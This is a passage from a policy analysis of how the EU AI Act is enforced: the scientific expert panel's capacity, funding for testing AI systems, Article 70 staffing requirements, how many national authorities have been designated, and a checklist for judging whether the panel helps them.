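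| Can warn the AI Office formally | Yes, through a qualified alert | No |
| Can help a national authority | Yes, if the AI Office accepts its request | Not a purpose of this tender |

At €450 a day, the tender's €9.08 million would pay for about 20,000 expert days, or roughly 336 for each member of the panel. But the tender also has to cover software, computing and complex experiments, which part-time advisers could not provide, so it makes sense to buy these from organisations. The Commission could then ask the panel to check whether the contractors' methods are sound.

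The panel is well placed to do this because the five areas it discussed in November closely match the subjects of the tender. But some of its members have ties to the contractors. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung has worked at GovAI. The panel's independence rules do not prevent this, because they cover ties to AI providers, not to the AI Office's suppliers. If the AI Office asks the panel to review the consortium's benchmark, the secretariat should assign members without such ties.

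The €9.08 million is the tender's planned value. The Commission may spend less, because winning bids can be lower and it may never order some of the on-demand services. It has chosen the contractors, so the work is going ahead, but the amount it pays depends on what they deliver.

The contracts may help national authorities indirectly. If the AI Office learned from a contractor how to test a model for discrimination, it could share the method with an authority investigating a hiring tool built on that model.

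### Money for testing AI systems

By early December 2026, there was still no designated AI laboratory to fund. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) includes enforcing the AI Act among its aims, but its lists of largest items and grant topics do not include testing support structures.

The Commission could still pay for a structure by buying its services, as it did with the model evaluators. The programme's budget line for AI (02 04 03) provides for about €114 million of purchases: €28 million in 2025, €59 million in 2026 and €27 million in 2027. These sums cover many kinds of AI project, and the Commission has not reserved them for testing.

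The programme does include the testing and experimentation facilities. The EU pays half the cost of their new work on generative AI, and member states may pay the rest. This funding may make it tempting to use the facilities for enforcement as well, despite the conflict of interest. If an authority borrowed their equipment, someone would still have to pay for the staff and for the time when companies could not use it.

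Funding is clearer in product law, where Union testing facilities are paid for their work and the EU may finance it. Article 84 includes only their list of tasks, so these funding rules do not automatically apply to AI. The Commission could adopt the same arrangement when it designates an AI testing support structure. Otherwise, a laboratory might have to charge each authority for every test.

Such a charge could be much higher than the fee for panel members. In the triage example, two doctors each judge 4,000 cases. At three minutes a case, this takes 400 hours, or 50 working days. Suppose a third doctor has to settle one case in ten, which takes another two and a half days, and two laboratory employees work on the test for ten weeks. At €450 a day for everyone, the total is:

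(50 + 2.5 + 100) × €450 = €68,625

This is more than six times the cost of the experts in the hiring example, and it does not include computers or the hospitals' work preparing the records. A small authority could probably pay for advice on designing a test but might not be able to pay for the test itself. Sharing the cost would help, since several countries could reuse the cases. EU funding would be simpler, because the first authority to investigate would not have to pay for cases that later benefited everyone else.

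Planned EU funding can be cut, as it was in October 2025, when the Commission reduced the budgets of several actions in the Digital Europe programme and cancelled two strands of work to make room for new priorities. The programme is the last under the EU's current seven-year budget, which ends in December 2027. The duties for Annex III systems begin that same month, so almost all the money for testing these systems against the new requirements will have to come from the next budget.

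## Whether the pool can meet national authorities' need for technical skill

Even a national authority that can pay for experts and tests needs its own staff to notice a problem, write a request to the panel and use the answer. Governments have published very little about how many such staff they employ.

### What Article 70 requires

The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires each country's authorities to have enough staff who together have an in-depth understanding of AI, data processing, cybersecurity and the rules on personal data. The staff must also know about fundamental rights, the health and safety risks of products, and the relevant technical standards and laws.

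These people must be "permanently available", so a government cannot meet the requirement by borrowing experts for a few days at a time. The article does not define a sufficient number, but member states must review their needs every year.

Member states must also report to the Commission on the staff and money their authorities have, and assess whether these are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due two years later. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which can make recommendations. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports, and none appears to be public.

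The reports may be hard to compare anyway. In June 2025 Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital department, reminded governments of the deadline in a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025). Its annex contains detailed questions about the authorities' legal powers but covers staff and money in one sentence, with no template. One country could therefore count every inspector who sometimes handles AI, while another counts only engineers.

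### How many authorities are in place

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. About six weeks later, the Commission's public list of single points of contact included seven countries (Euronews, 2025). By March 2026 it included eight, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The national decision was not yet final for three of the eight, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

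The Commission's list understates progress. The Future of Life Institute checked each member state's laws and announcements and, by 17 June 2026, counted nine with both required authorities. These are a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess products before sale. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) were blank on the Commission's list in the spring. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither.

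Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), became the country's market surveillance authority and single point of contact on 29 July, after the June count. Denmark's position is less clear than that count suggests. A Danish law designating three market surveillance authorities took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not named a national supervisor. The article concerned the transparency rules that had just begun to apply, which the earlier law may not cover.

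*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives much larger numbers. Its mapping of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, dated 1 September, lists 72 bodies with a role under the Act, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Primary sources such as laws and decrees support 60 of the entries. But the total is not a reliable count of working authorities. The mapping describes Austria and Belgium as having centralised systems, although neither had appointed an authority by June. It also seems to omit some bodies, since Ireland alone has designated 15 market surveillance authorities.

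About two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as financial supervisors and data protection agencies. These bodies know their sectors, but the 15 Irish authorities, for example, are unlikely to all employ a specialist in testing for bias. Ireland planned to set up a central AI office by August 2026, which could share specialists among them.

All these counts measure legal designations, not staff, and an authority can exist in law for months before it hires anyone who can examine an AI system. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) is also based on documents, and includes authorities that governments had only announced or proposed.

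Countries have been much quicker to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. Belgium had 20 of these bodies on the Commission's list but no market surveillance authority to organise the technical tests they can request.

### Germany's staffing figures

Germany has published some of the most detailed figures. The government's bill estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 full-time posts for its specialist tasks under the new law and another 9.8 for support. Of the 33.2 posts, 23 are in the highest grade of the civil service. The specialist staff would cost €3.68 million a year, or about €111,000 per post. Equipment and overheads would bring the annual total to €6.2 million.

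These are planned posts, and "specialist" includes more than engineers, because the regulator also has to handle complaints, legal questions and advice to companies. The government told the Bundestag that the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff in the regulator's telecommunications division were supervising compliance with EU digital rules on 1 January 2026. That figure covers the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act, so the regulator probably had far fewer than the planned 33 people working on AI at that point, seven months before it received its new powers.

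A smaller country would need fewer people, but not in proportion to its population. A hiring tool is as hard to test in Malta as in Germany, and every authority has to cover the same subjects listed in Article 70.

### How much time the panel could supply

With three members on each task, the panel's 60 experts can form at most 20 teams that share no members. The real number would be lower, because some members would have conflicts of interest and others would lack the right expertise. Members can serve on several teams, so the panel's capacity depends more on their available time than on the number of separate teams.

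The European Commission's call for experts did not set a number of working days. Members agreed to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them, comment on drafts and devote "the necessary effort" to their tasks. The table is based on the assumption that each member also spends 20 days a year on tasks, and it includes results for 10 and 40 days.

| Assumed days per member | Total days a year | Full-time posts (220 days each) | Jobs the size of the hiring case (20 days) | Days per member state |
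|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 2.7 | 30 | 22 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 5.5 | 60 | 44 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 10.9 | 120 | 89 |

On the middle assumption, the whole panel would supply about a sixth of the specialist staff time that Germany planned for its regulator alone. Even if each member worked 40 days, which would be a lot for someone with a full-time job, the panel would supply only a third.

The table also leaves out the AI Office's needs. If the Office used half of the 1,200 days, each member state would have about 22 left, enough for one case like the hiring tool. That would help with a difficult case but would not cover an authority's routine work. The Commission cannot simply appoint more members when demand rises, because its own regulation caps the panel at 60.

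### Which skills transfer

The Commission recruited members mainly for their knowledge of general-purpose models, while national authorities must judge finished systems in particular fields. Many testing skills are useful for both. Someone who can design a fair benchmark for a language model can also design a fair comparison of CVs to test a hiring system. But authorities need other people to explain what the results mean for an employer or a patient.

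| Field | What panel members could contribute | What the authority must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Paired tests for bias; checks on how a language model reads CVs | Employment law, local CVs and knowledge of how employers use rankings |
| Credit | Fairness measures and a review of the lender's statistics | Lending rules, repayment data and knowledge of the credit market |
| Health | Sample design; checks on whether answers change between runs | Doctors to judge the cases, and knowledge of medical device law |
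| Policing | Error rates; resistance to deliberate manipulation | Criminal procedure, and staff cleared to read the documents |

Many high-risk systems do not use a general-purpose model. A bank might calculate credit scores with a much simpler program trained on past loans. Red teaming a chatbot is poor preparation for examining that program, although a panel member who knows statistics well could still help.

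Financial supervisors may not need much help. In a statement to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) wrote that Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, already has experience checking AI components in credit-risk models and would have to adapt its methods to the AI Act rather than build them from scratch. Novelli and colleagues (2024) also wrote that banks have used machine learning for decades and that their supervisors have gained a lot of experience testing these models since the 2008 financial crisis. The panel could be more useful to a labour inspectorate that has never tested software.

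Panel members' expertise best matches the rules that already apply. The call asked for people who understand watermarks for AI-generated content, and national authorities have been enforcing transparency rules that require such content to be marked. The call also asked for experts in filters and other safeguards, who could help with the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

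The ban comes from the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It covers apps designed for this purpose, but according to Recital 12, a provider can also break the rule if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and it has not taken reasonable precautions. An inspector may therefore have to test whether a filter still works when a user rephrases a request. Panel members who do red teaming already know how to run this kind of test. The AI Office handles the largest developers' own image generators, but national authorities usually remain responsible for a small company's app built on someone else's model.

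Individual members may also know more about a field than the call required. The Commission publishes their CVs, so an authority can look for relevant experience and mention it in its request. This can help the Commission, which chooses the team, pick suitable experts.

### The panel's term and the high-risk duties

The first panel will serve for only six months after the duties for Annex III systems begin, and its term will end two months before the duties for products begin. Few national cases may reach it in those six months, because the new duties do not immediately cover every system on the market. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, a company can keep selling a type of high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the deadline. The exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first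 sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a similar one launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

Demand should grow as companies redesign old systems and launch new ones. Most national requests about high-risk systems will probably go to the second panel or later ones, so the criteria in the next call matter more to national authorities than the membership of the first panel.

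The Commission may have to write those criteria before it knows what authorities need. The last selection took 50 weeks from call to appointments. If the next one takes as long, the call for a panel starting in June 2028 would have to open by mid-June 2027. National reports on staff and money are not due until 2 August that year, and the high-risk duties begin four months later.

The Commission could easily reduce this problem. It must consult the AI Board on the number of experts before each term, and could ask governments at the same time which skills they lack. It could then renew the members it needs for work on general-purpose models and use the call to find people who know medicine, recruitment or policing.

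### The case for sharing experts

Cost is a good reason for a shared pool. Assuming the Commission's usual daily rate, an authority that needs a bias specialist for 20 days a year would pay at most €9,000 for the panel's time. A full-time post like those planned in Germany would cost about €111,000, which makes sense only if there is enough work for the whole year.

Small countries would benefit most from the pool. Cyprus has made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and single point of contact. An office with so many roles can't easily employ a separate expert for each kind of AI system. The 22 days in the estimate above would matter far more in Cyprus than in Germany. But no country is known to have received help yet, so there is no evidence that small countries will get a fair share.

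Borrowed experts can also give authorities a common method. Marcelin reports that researchers worry enforcement by separate national bodies will be uneven. EU data protection law requires authorities to follow a set procedure for cooperating on cross-border cases, whereas the AI Board mainly advises and coordinates. If the panel published a good way to test hiring tools, authorities in other countries could use it without borrowing experts.

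A common method would make the evidence more consistent, but not necessarily the decisions. Two authorities could run the same test, find the same gap between men and women, and disagree about whether the gap broke the law. The Act also does not require an authority to follow the panel's advice.

Supporters can also argue that national authorities now need less help, because the Omnibus moved supervision of some of the hardest systems to the AI Office. It also removed most of the requirements for machinery from the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

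The change for machinery does not reduce the need for technical skill, however, because machinery inspectors will still have to judge whether AI safety systems work, but under a different law. They may also lose access to the panel, because an authority's request must concern market surveillance under the AI Act. Moving chatbots to the AI Office relieves national authorities of more work, but the Office may then need the same panel members to help with it.

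### The case for permanent staff

Part-time experts cannot do an authority's daily work. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement, and its staff must decide which complaints are serious. In the hypothetical hiring case, the authority's staff collected 4,000 results and read the firm's documents before they asked for help. Without that work, they could not have shown that they needed experts or told the experts what to examine.

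National authorities also have reason not to depend on the panel because the AI Office needs its help too. All the panel's publicly known work so far has been for the Office. Many national authorities are still being set up and may not have asked for help, so this does not prove that the Office is crowding them out. According to the European Commission's account of the AI Board's November meeting, governments were still discussing how to appoint these authorities. The risk will become clearer once several countries have open cases during a major investigation of a model.

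National authorities struggle to recruit permanent specialists, partly because AI companies can pay them more. The pool could help, because a professor who would not leave a university to join a regulator might still advise one for seven days. The authority would still need at least one person who understands the professor's advice, and it would have to pay that person enough to stay.

Local language and law limit a visiting expert less than they might seem to. Much of a test's design is the same in any language. An expert from Finland could decide how many pairs of CVs a Portuguese authority needs and how to analyse the results, while local staff wrote the CVs. The expert could not judge whether the results showed a breach of Portuguese employment law, but the authority has to decide that itself.

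The pool will be most useful to authorities that already have a few capable technical staff. An authority with none needs help more but would struggle to write a convincing request, run the test or defend the result in court. Lending it experts would not solve the shortage, and might hide it if the government used their help as a reason not to recruit.

A few permanent staff could make a large difference. A country that divides enforcement among many regulators could put three or four technical people in one office that serves them all, similar to the competence centre Novelli and colleagues recommended. The office could handle ordinary cases and ask the panel about the few it could not solve.

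### A checklist for judging performance

By early December 2026, no national request to the panel was publicly known, and the Commission had not announced a testing support structure. The measures below would show whether the arrangements work once authorities begin to use them.

| Measure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made | Number from each country each year | Countries with few specialists never ask |
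| Requests refused | Number, and whether the reason was a weak request or a busy panel | Most refusals are for lack of capacity |
| Requests completed | Finished jobs and expert days used | Work stops when the panel's term ends |
| Response times | Days until the decision, the appointment of a team and the final advice | The decision is quick but the advice takes many months |
| Spread across member states | Expert days for each country, next to its number of requests | A few large authorities get most of the help |
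| Tests delivered | Number, type of system and time taken | No testing structure is ready by December 2027 |
| Effects on cases | Whether the authority used the advice, and whether its decision survived a legal challenge | Advice arrives after the authority has decided |

The AI Office could supply most of the figures on requests. National authorities would have to report what happened in their cases, which they could do in the annual reports they must already send to the Commission.

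A low number of requests could mean that authorities have enough specialists, that they have few cases, or that they have nobody who can write a request. The staffing reports due in August 2027 would help distinguish these explanations if governments counted technical staff separately.

The last measure should include cases where the experts found nothing wrong. If panel members show that a suspected hiring tool treats men and women equally, the authority can close the case and the company can keep selling the tool. Counting only bans and fines would miss this benefit and reward authorities for finding infringements.
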